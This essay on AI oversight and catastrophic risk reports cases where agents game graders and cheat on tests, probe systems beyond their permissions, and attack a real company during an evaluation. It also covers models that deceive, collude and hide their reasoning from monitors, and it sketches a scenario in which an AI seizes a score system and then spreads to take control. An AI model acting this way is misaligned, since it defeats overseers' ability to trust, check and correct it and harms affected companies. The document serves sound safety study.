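Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it treats a situation as real, but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8%. If the next model recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate will drop to about 1.5%. The developer might announce that misbehaviour had fallen by almost half, although nothing had changed for users.

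Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, so developers can't assume that its real behavior is always somewhat worse than the test result. Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it took a scenario to be a game or a simulation without consequences, according to PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of their study.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, but this didn't make them careful. They spent a great deal of effort working out how OpenAI would score them, but got it wrong. Most already had the answer they needed, but they carried on attacking a real company for days because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. It didn't, so continuing the attack did not improve their scores. A model that treats everything as part of a test may do real damage if the test isn't sealed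 off from the world.

### Supervising something more capable

If AI becomes better than people at AI research, people will have to supervise work they couldn't have done themselves. Research on how a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a stronger system is called *scalable oversight*. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on one obstacle to it, lists several ideas, such as having two AIs debate in front of a judge or asking an AI to criticise its own answers.

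Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets harder as the difference in ability grows. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer on one side and a model that tried to get past it on the other:

- *Debate.* A judge listens to two opposing debaters and decides which of them is right.
- *Mafia.* Five villagers try to identify the one secret killer among them.
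- *Backdoor code.* One model hides a harmful behaviour in a program, and another inspects the program for it.
- *Wargame.* An AI tries to escape from a fictional company, and a monitor tries to prevent it.

Engels and colleagues compared each model's skill at a game with its general ability, using chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They used the trends to calculate how often oversight would succeed when the system being overseen was rated 400 points above its overseer. The success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for the wargame, and they were lower still for more capable systems.

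These figures assume *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to supervise the next. Each step is easier than one big jump, but every step has to work. If each of five steps had a 90% chance of success, for example, the whole chain would succeed only 59% of the time. The same calculation would apply to a company that wanted each generation of AI to supervise the next.

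The games are much simpler than real research, and models in 2025 were far less capable than today's, so these percentages aren't reliable forecasts. I would put more weight on the differences between the games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, the attacker gained more from extra ability than the overseer did, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better. So developers may be able to choose forms of checking that favour the overseer. But debate works only if the debaters really oppose each other, and in July hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart cooperated.

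### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

Suppose a company has a model grade its successor's attempts during training, and the model treats a passed test as proof of good work. The model would give high marks to shortcuts that pass the tests, and training would make those shortcuts more common. The successor might then grade the next model the same way. The grades would look excellent in every generation, so a person who saw only the grades would have no reason to worry.

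Part of this has already happened without a chain of generations. OpenAI found that in one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. Its automated grading sometimes rewarded them for it. For instance, the agent that copied the program it was meant to recreate received a high score. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later.

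Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test how cheating spreads between them. Each programming problem included one faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat.

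The habit sometimes carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

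These results are a good reason to worry about agents that share their work, but they are weaker evidence about successive generations. Vaid's agents never changed their weights, whereas training a successor changes its weights. Reading a predecessor's notes is a much weaker influence than learning from thousands of its grades, so inherited flaws could be more persistent than the 39% suggests. They could also be less common if people check a sample of the grades.

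### How to measure the gap

Outsiders can now say little about whether oversight at AI companies is getting better or worse. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report how much of the self-improvement loop they have automated, according to Mowshowitz. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it asked for measurements that would give earlier warning. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

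Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements, several of which bear directly on oversight. The last column combines their cautions with some fairly obvious difficulties.

| What to measure | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether monitors catch sabotage | Tell an AI to sabotage research in a controlled test and count how often the company's systems notice | Doesn't show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
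| Defects that get past review | Go back over AI-written work and compare defect rates under light and heavy oversight | Takes the most effort, and some defects stay hidden |
| Real attempts to subvert research | Count incidents and grade their severity | A higher count may only mean better detection |
| AI's part in major decisions | Survey staff after decisions about research priorities, training and release | Staff may not know how far AI's advice shaped a decision |
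| Time that people spend on oversight | Use software to record how researchers spend their day | Raises privacy concerns and can't tell careful review from careless review |
| What AI may do without approval | Keep a list of permissions for each system | Shows what the rules allow, not whether anyone follows them |

Companies could start with staff surveys, time records and permission lists, which need the least work. Reviewing past defects is much harder but comes closest to measuring the oversight gap. The easier measures aren't enough. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, for example, almost every pull request may have received some review, by a person or an AI, while the share with a written human comment fell by nearly half.

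It would also help to record how long it takes, after an agent's first serious violation, for someone with the authority to stop it to find out. A company can have excellent monitors and still do badly on this, as OpenAI did in June, if the person who receives the alert decides it isn't important.

Companies may refuse to publish some of these figures for commercial reasons. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps combining them into industry totals. But a total could look good even if the company furthest ahead had the worst oversight, so officials would need to see each company's figures too.

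## Would loss of oversight lead to catastrophe?

An AI that nobody can check might still do what people hoped. Loss of oversight would lead to catastrophe only if the AI also did something people wanted to stop and was capable enough to keep them from stopping it.

"Catastrophe" could mean several things. Mowshowitz distinguishes between a *point of no return*, after which human decisions can't in practice change the outcome; a visible takeover, in which AI is clearly in charge; and everyone's death. People might pass the point of no return without noticing. The most pessimistic writers think everyone's death would follow almost automatically.

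### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a basic case that AI is dangerous, tells a story about one way disaster might happen, and then discusses what to do, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. With several colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they also put the case in a long essay, MIRI's *The Problem*. The argument has five main steps:

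1. *Developers grow AI instead of designing it.* Training sets a model's weights, but nobody can read them and explain why the model made a particular choice.
2. *Training doesn't fix an AI's goals.* Developers reward behaviour, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. The AI will probably end up with a goal that nobody intended.
3. *Most goals make power and self-preservation useful.* An AI can't pursue its goal after someone has switched it off or given it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent both.
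4. *A far more capable system would win.* If people got in its way, they would lose.
5. *There is no second try.* Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

MIRI explains why it thinks AI would win by comparing it to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as other people. Every week they would do nearly 200 years' worth of thinking. Thinking faster wouldn't speed up their experiments as much, but MIRI expects them to get around this by planning carefully and using very small machines or engineered microbes, which they could test quickly.

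The AI could kill people without hating them. It might do so to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, or because it had another use for the resources that keep them alive. It might also build so much machinery that the waste heat made Earth uninhabitable.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes a milder claim in *Why Would AI Aim To Defeat Humanity*, published on Cold Takes. He thinks that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely unless people take specific countermeasures. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could find adequate countermeasures in time.

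### Could a brilliant AI have terrible goals?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, an idea he called the *orthogonality thesis*. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might understand human morality better than any philosopher, and use this knowledge to persuade people to give it more steel.

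Some people hope that intelligence and goodness go together. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple discusses moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. He hopes aligned AIs might recognise shared notions of good and band together to defend them, and he has lowered his estimate of the chance of doom to 5%. The usual reply is that knowing what is right doesn't make anyone do it, since a fraudster can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it.

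That reply seems right to most people who work on the problem, but it gives the doomers' case only limited support. The orthogonality thesis is only that a brilliant AI *could* have terrible goals, so doomers need a separate reason to think that it will.

### Would most goals lead to a fight with people?

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as more resources and protection from being switched off. Bostrom developed the idea under the name *instrumental convergence*. Similarly, more money would help both a person who wants to sail around the world and one who wants to open a bakery.

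Most people who want money don't rob banks, because they might get caught, have other values, and usually need only a limited amount. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* therefore adds a condition to the claim that power is useful for many different goals. A wide variety of goals would also have to favour strategies that kill all humans, if the AI had the opportunity.

Fear of getting caught is one reason people don't rob banks, and a superintelligent AI might be almost certain not to get caught. But it could still have other reasons for restraint. An AI that wanted to cure a disease and also cared somewhat about people might collect a lot of resources without hurting anyone. So the argument for catastrophe depends mostly on whether training would also give AI values like concern for people.

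### Does training leave goals to chance?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans for one simple thing, passing on their genes, but humans ended up with a mix of other desires. A taste for sugar and fat, for example, once helped them survive and now leads them to invent junk food. They also invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if such a long process with such a clear target produced creatures that care about something else, developers shouldn't expect to do better.

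Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued against this analogy in "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" (2023) and related posts. Natural selection shaped brains only indirectly, by selecting genes. Those genes built brains with a few innate rewards, and each brain then learned its values over a lifetime. AI training directly adjusts the network, so Pope considers it much more like a child's learning than like evolution.

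On his account, people love ice cream because they tried it and their brains rewarded them for it. The fairly mundane lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding a model for things they don't want it to do. MIRI accepts that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both tend to find simple solutions that are just good enough.

MIRI also compares an AI's possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, criticised this sort of reasoning in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024). They pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't work. The great majority of networks that fit a set of training examples perfectly would give nonsense on new ones, yet training reliably finds networks that do well on new examples. The number of bad possibilities is therefore very weak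 evidence about what training will produce.

This is probably the best objection to the book's argument, but it doesn't show that training will produce the goal developers want. A network that does well on new examples has learned to do whatever earned it high scores, and scores only approximate what developers want.

Belrose and Pope were much more confident, putting the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% in "AI is easy to control" (2023). In a debate that October, which the podcaster Liron Shapira has republished as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope said that alignment "has been basically solved". He credited imitation of human examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Shapira replied that someone surveying Earth a million years ago would have seen fish swimming and beavers building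 dams, and would have found it absurd that a species might one day go to the Moon. He meant that we may learn little from today's AI about a far more general one.

Researchers have since run experiments on how training shapes goals. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code, and it began to behave badly in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Even Yudkowsky was among those who saw good news in this. If one bad habit could spread to the rest of a model's behaviour, a few good ones might too, and developers wouldn't have to teach it every value separately.

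Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic got a different result in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, the sort that encourage cheating, and called it Hacker Opus. It cheated readily on tasks that someone was going to grade but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but it would do both if the researchers said they would grade it and made a grader clearly visible.

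These experiments support Pope's view that training strongly shapes a model's values, and they make it hard to see an AI's goals as random. They are also evidence that alignment is not solved, because the effects of bad training spread everywhere in one experiment but stayed within graded tasks in the other, and nobody had reliably predicted this. Pope's lesson also depends on developers not rewarding bad behaviour, and OpenAI's automated grading has already rewarded it. Evans says that alignment "is not solved", according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*.

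### Does AI have to want anything?

Andreessen's objection is that people write AI's code, and code can't want anything any more than a toaster can.

People don't write the part of an AI that matters here. *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, stresses that although AI is code running on computers, it is unlike traditional handcrafted software. MIRI avoids any claim about feelings. It says an AI has a goal, in the relevant sense, if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome. For example, the chess program Stockfish presumably doesn't want anything, but it pursues checkmate relentlessly and changes its plans when an opponent interferes.

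Stockfish is a slightly awkward example for MIRI, though. It would lose a game if someone unplugged the computer, but it does nothing to prevent this because it deals only with a chessboard. To be dangerous in MIRI's sense, an AI has to combine Stockfish's persistence with broad knowledge of the world, including people.

Today's agents have some of both. Those that attacked Hugging Face in July pursued a test score through several companies' computer systems, whether or not they were conscious. OpenAI presented the incident largely as a failure of containment. In *AI #178*, Mowshowitz objected that although better containment was needed, the main problem was the models' willingness to complete a task by methods they knew nobody wanted. OpenAI has a point, because better containment would have stopped these agents. But Mowshowitz's objection matters more to the doomers' argument, which is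 about what an AI tries to do once it can no longer be contained.

### Christiano's version

In his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano began with something developers already train models to get, a high score. He doesn't assume that AI will end up with some random goal.

Models sometimes get the highest score by cheating, so training teaches them to cheat. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, some models stop, but others learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the available fixes.

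It is less obvious how an AI that cheats on tasks would end up seizing power. Mowshowitz sketches the steps in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). If a task is hard enough, the best way to get a high score may be to take over the system that records it. People could discover this and undo it, so the AI does better if it also controls the company's other systems, ideally without anyone noticing. Other companies or the government might still intervene, so people become obstacles and the AI has a reason to go further.

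Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures for 80,000 Hours, says that, on Christiano's account, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano asked what would happen if AI systems failed in the same way in 2028. According to 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, he described a scenario in which a group of AIs takes control of one company, spreads across the internet to other organisations and wins some people over. The AIs would prefer people to be distracted and everything people rely on to be hacked.

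Mowshowitz finds this plausible but says the AI might stop once it had its high score, or decide that a takeover was too risky, or people might notice in time. Much depends on how far ahead the AI's goals extend. An agent whose only goal is a high score on today's task has little use for controlling a country next year, but that control might be useful to an agent whose goal is to keep its score or go on getting high scores.

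Hacker Opus kept its ordinary values through a great deal of bad training, which makes Christiano's scenario look less likely. But those values did not hold when the researchers made a grader visible, and companies that automate their research may have AI graders watching almost everything.

### Christiano's probabilities

Christiano has given several estimates, and quoting them without their conditions can misrepresent them. The September figures in the table come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which took them from Gizmodo.

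| What happens | By when | On what condition | His estimate | When he gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control | Within one year | None reported | 4% | September |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Within three years | None reported | 15% | September |
| Superintelligence | Within one year | Developers don't slow down | About one in three | November |
| Loss of control | Within one year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% | November |
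| Loss of control | Within one year | Full speed, with no precautions that would slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% | November |
| AI takeover | No date | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way | About 50% | November |

The estimates are fairly consistent with one another, though they could still be wrong. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and a takeover is then as likely as not, the chance of a takeover within the year is about 17%, which fits "significantly more than 10%".

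His one-year estimate seems to have more than doubled in two months. His main reasons are AI's sudden progress in mathematics and computer science, and METR's assessment of Anthropic. He also cites a Center for AI Safety test in which AI does jobs that would take a freelancer about ten hours. A year ago AI did under 2% of them acceptably, and he says it now does around 40%.

Christiano has no quantitative model behind these numbers. He expects the real risk to be well below 50%, because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest path, but he thinks it would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. Wiblin stresses that Christiano spoke only for himself, not for the OpenAI Foundation or its board. According to Infobae, Gizmodo noted that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them, but thought it would be cynical to consider only that.

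Christiano is also less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would die. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. Even if they didn't, he would consider the end of human self-government terrible.

### Would the more capable side win?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, compares losing oversight of AI to playing chess against a program that calculates further ahead than any person can. The human player will lose, even though they may not know how.

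In chess, however, both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with enough time to think could probably beat Stockfish if it started without its queen. In a real conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the resources, including armies, factories and power stations. Gary Marcus thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

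The doomers reply that people are giving AI the resources it would need to cause a catastrophe. Companies build AI to use it, so they connect it to their customers, money and machines. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself indispensable, or stay hidden, until it could defeat humanity. Christiano adds that by 2030 there could be billions of AI systems that are better than the best people at everything and think much faster. He expects them to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons design.

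The chess comparison leaves out that people would presumably have AI on their side too, which Dalrymple is counting on. That would help only if those AIs were trustworthy and roughly as capable as the hostile ones, and the agents at OpenAI in July turned out to be quite willing to cooperate with each other. People might also find it hard to give up AI they didn't trust because, as Christiano points out in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), they would be at risk if other companies and countries kept using theirs.

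Another reason for hope is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so a superintelligence might prefer to trade with people. MIRI replies that once people had cars, they stopped "trading" with horses and turned many of the horses into glue. Trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more from trading than from taking. Whether an AI would gain more from taking depends on how dangerous a fight would be, and therefore on how much power people would still have.

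### Would there be a second try?

Reviewers of the book were particularly doubtful about this step. Clara Collier pointed out in the magazine Asterisk that the step depends on AI becoming much more capable very suddenly, which Yudkowsky and Soares do little to establish. If AI improves more gradually, people will see the same faults in weaker systems first and can work on them. William MacAskill made a similar point. He also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares move too easily from imperfect alignment, which is true of every model so far and every human employee, to catastrophic misalignment.

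The events of 2026 partly support the reviewers, because developers did get a second try. Agents cheated, cooperated and broke into real companies while people could still stop them, and developers have changed their methods as a result.

MIRI replies that the most important test, whether an AI would take over if it could, can't happen in advance. Watching someone play a board game doesn't show whether they would abuse great power, particularly if they know you are watching. An AI that planned to take over would behave well until it could succeed, so fixing the faults people can see might leave the dangerous one in place.

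The answer also depends on speed. If three years' worth of AI progress happened in four months, as it did in many of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, people might get plenty of warnings but have no time to learn from them. Collier is right that the book needs an argument for a sudden jump, but the research on intelligence explosions provides a fairly respectable one.

### How much of this can anyone test?

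The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI, responded to the book in 2025 with "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Their complaint is reasonable, because if a badly behaved AI confirms the theory and a well-behaved AI might only be pretending, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory before the catastrophe it predicts.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their claim can't be tested in advance because of the nature of the problem, not because of a trick in their argument. The claim that superintelligence will be safe can't be tested in advance either. But they say extinction is more than 90% likely, and a claim that confident needs more support than the claim that we don't know.

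AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* points out that the argument depends on quantities, not logic: how many badly motivated AIs there are, how much more capable they are, and how easily they can do damage. Suppose the conclusion requires all five steps. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 33% chance. To get to 90%, each step needs about 98% on average. This arithmetic can mislead, since a catastrophe might happen in some other way even if one of the steps is false. But it shows how someone can find every step likely and still think that people will probably survive.

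Recent evidence bears on some steps far more than on others.

| Step | What recent evidence shows | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Developers grow AI | This is true of today's models, and few researchers dispute it | Whether people will learn to read networks well enough to matter |
| Training doesn't fix goals | Training shapes values strongly, sometimes in ways that surprise developers | Whether the unintended goals of a superintelligence would be harmful enough to cause a catastrophe |
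| Power is useful for most goals | Agents have taken access that nobody gave them to finish a task | Whether any AI would seek lasting power over people |
| The more capable side wins | Agents have broken into several companies, but people stopped them | Nearly all of it |
| There is no second try | So far people have had warnings and survived them | Whether an AI that could win would give any warning |

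Even the better-supported steps rest on evidence from today's models, which may be a poor guide to later ones. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects the next generation of AI to work more like a brain and to be ruthless, however friendly Claude seems now. He could be right, but if so, the misbehaviour of today's models is also weaker evidence for the doomers than it looks.

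### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this slower route in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

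AI could weaken that dependence gradually. A company replaces staff because AI is cheaper, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. No single decision looks dangerous, and anyone who refuses to use AI falls behind competitors who do. Eventually a government might get most of its income from taxing AI companies and have much less reason to care what its citizens want, which is already a problem in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

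These changes could reinforce each other. People with less economic importance would have less political influence, which would make it harder for them to pass laws protecting their economic position. They might still hold elections and own shares, but no longer understand the systems making decisions well enough to steer them.

One objection is that people would notice they were losing control and could ask their own AIs for help, and well-aligned AIs might give excellent advice on how to stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each AI with its user doesn't solve the problem, because the pressure comes from competition between users. A manager may know that handing over one more decision is bad for humanity and still do it to keep the firm in business. Governments have sometimes restrained such competition, for example with labour laws, but they did so while they needed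 workers' votes and taxes.

Not all oil-rich countries neglect their citizens. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil, and it still is. So it may matter a lot whether people protect their institutions before their labor stops being economically necessary.

This route doesn't depend on the evolution analogy or on cheating, and it would remain possible even if Andreessen were right that AI wants nothing. But there is hardly any direct evidence for it yet. Most executives still report that AI has made no difference to employment at their firms, and researchers at the AI companies still choose their own goals. Kulveit and colleagues think this route could end in extinction, but people might instead live comfortably for a long time in a world they no longer ran, which would still be a catastrophe by Christiano's standard.

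## Why do optimists think advanced AI can be kept under control?

Optimists expect developers and governments to fix failures like the attack on Hugging Face before AI can cause much worse ones, so they don't have to think today's AI is safe. Some of their reasons are about AI itself and others are about the world around it, so a person can reject one and still accept the rest.

### Alignment improves with practice

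When developers release an important model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes how they tested it and what they found. Alignment tests check, for example, whether the model lies, flatters users, cheats on tasks or does things nobody authorised. Sometimes other AIs do the testing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents a situation that might lead the model to misbehave and talks to it for up to five turns. An AI judge then scores the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

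Models have been doing better on tests like these. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that as models became more capable, they became better aligned on several measures, including how closely they follow their developer's written rules. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" and said he would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after careful reflection and what an average person would. But he was still very worried about future models.

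A setback came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model continued projects without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

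The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. This is plausible because a missing permission is also an obstacle, and training that rewards persistence might teach a model to get around missing permissions along with other obstacles.

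Optimists can fairly count OpenAI's decision to shelve a planned launch as a success, since the company found the problem before customers did. But the episode also shows that a more capable model can be worse aligned than the one before it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether the company had fixed the problem or decided to tolerate more of it.

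The tests have also become less reliable. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that the earlier GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that someone was testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

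In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to launch unauthorised attacks on software that other people rely on, according to Mint. The institute stressed that its tests attacked no real systems.

Barak had warned in March that alignment wasn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. If a company halves the rate at which its agents break rules but runs ten times as many agents, it has five times as many violations, and each may do more damage because the agents are more capable.

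### AI can do safety research

AI safety has more promising ideas than researchers to test them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers. In August, Chen and colleagues tried something broader during a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

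The researchers chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery, invented facts, power seeking and giving in to *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading existing research, proposing training methods and testing them on a small open model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

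The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70%, for example, has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues measured each failure on several benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and then takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have been 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

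For all ten failures, the best method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and they did so on all seven. The figures for deception in the table come from *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, published by Anthropic.

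| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods for each failure | 30 ideas across seven failures |
| Could revise an idea after seeing results | Yes | No |
| Approximate cost per hour | $4 for each agent, not counting the chips that trained the models | $150 for each person |
| Share of the deception gap closed | 85% | 20% |

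Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest. The best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck, and people would surely have done better if they could have tested and improved their ideas. Researchers at the leading companies might also have had stronger ideas. But the agents did just as well when they weren't given a human idea to start from, which is some evidence that they didn't need much guidance on this kind of problem.

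In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training used only about 2,400 examples. This is a small but real case of an AI helping to align a stronger one, though people had chosen the goals and the tests.

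The fixes may have made the models worse at following precise instructions. This ability fell in all ten main runs, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be chance, so the checks allowed it, but a drop in every run looks like a real effect.

Chen and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to research that lacks clear measurements. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks. Some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need long, expensive runs to study them. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

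The usual objection is that a flawed AI may do safety work whose flaws people can't detect. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to get a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method. This is reassuring about agents that make little effort to hide their cheating, but much less so about agents that are good at hiding it.

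The objection is strongest where no benchmark exists. Suppose an AI invents a way to make its successor honest, and people test the successor on questions they can answer themselves. A model that always tells the truth would pass, but so would one that lies only when nobody can check, so people might approve the method whether or not it works. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes evaluating such work as a central difficulty, and a worse one if the AI is deliberately working against the people it is supposed to help. The essay's hopeful answer is that AI could also do a great deal of research on how to evaluate AI.

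In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Dario Amodei calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but warns that "we may not be able to trust the work of the AI system". Barak doesn't expect an AI scientist to solve alignment in one go either. He argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that companies will have widely deployed powerful agents before such a scientist exists, and that safety needs many layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea.

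Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. If he is right, layering several approaches would matter a great deal. With four approaches that each had a 40% chance of working, there would be an 87% chance that at least one worked, provided that they failed independently. But if they all depend on people being able to tell good behaviour from a good imitation, they could all fail together, and four would be little better than one.

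### AI can watch other AI

People can't read everything that thousands of agents do, but other AIs can. In March, Barak wrote that people had arguably already lost the ability to keep AI safe through human supervision alone, yet alignment was improving. He attributed much of this to models that monitor other models, and called it perhaps the most important good news so far.

Using AI models to monitor each other works only if they don't collude. A comment on the LessWrong post *It's 2030 and we fucked up how did it happen* explains that they mostly haven't because today's models basically do the job they are given. If one copy has to complete a task and another has to report on how well the first did, each does its own job. A developer who wants more certainty can add more monitors.

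Suppose each monitor misses one violation in five. If their mistakes are independent, three monitors will all miss the same violation less than 1% of the time. But if copies of the same model share a blind spot that covers one violation in ten, a hundred of them will still miss those violations. More monitors also won't help if they all have goals of their own.

The evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to do things nobody had authorised. This was alarming, but the agents were all trying to do well on the same test, and nobody had assigned some of them to watch the others. In Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference, by contrast, a minority of the agents resisted the cheating. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, so testing each model separately may not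 be enough.

According to Mowshowitz, Barak has since argued that AI monitoring could keep people in charge if aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. Misaligned AI would still exist, much as criminals do, but the aligned systems would use their lead to stop it from becoming capable enough to endanger the world.

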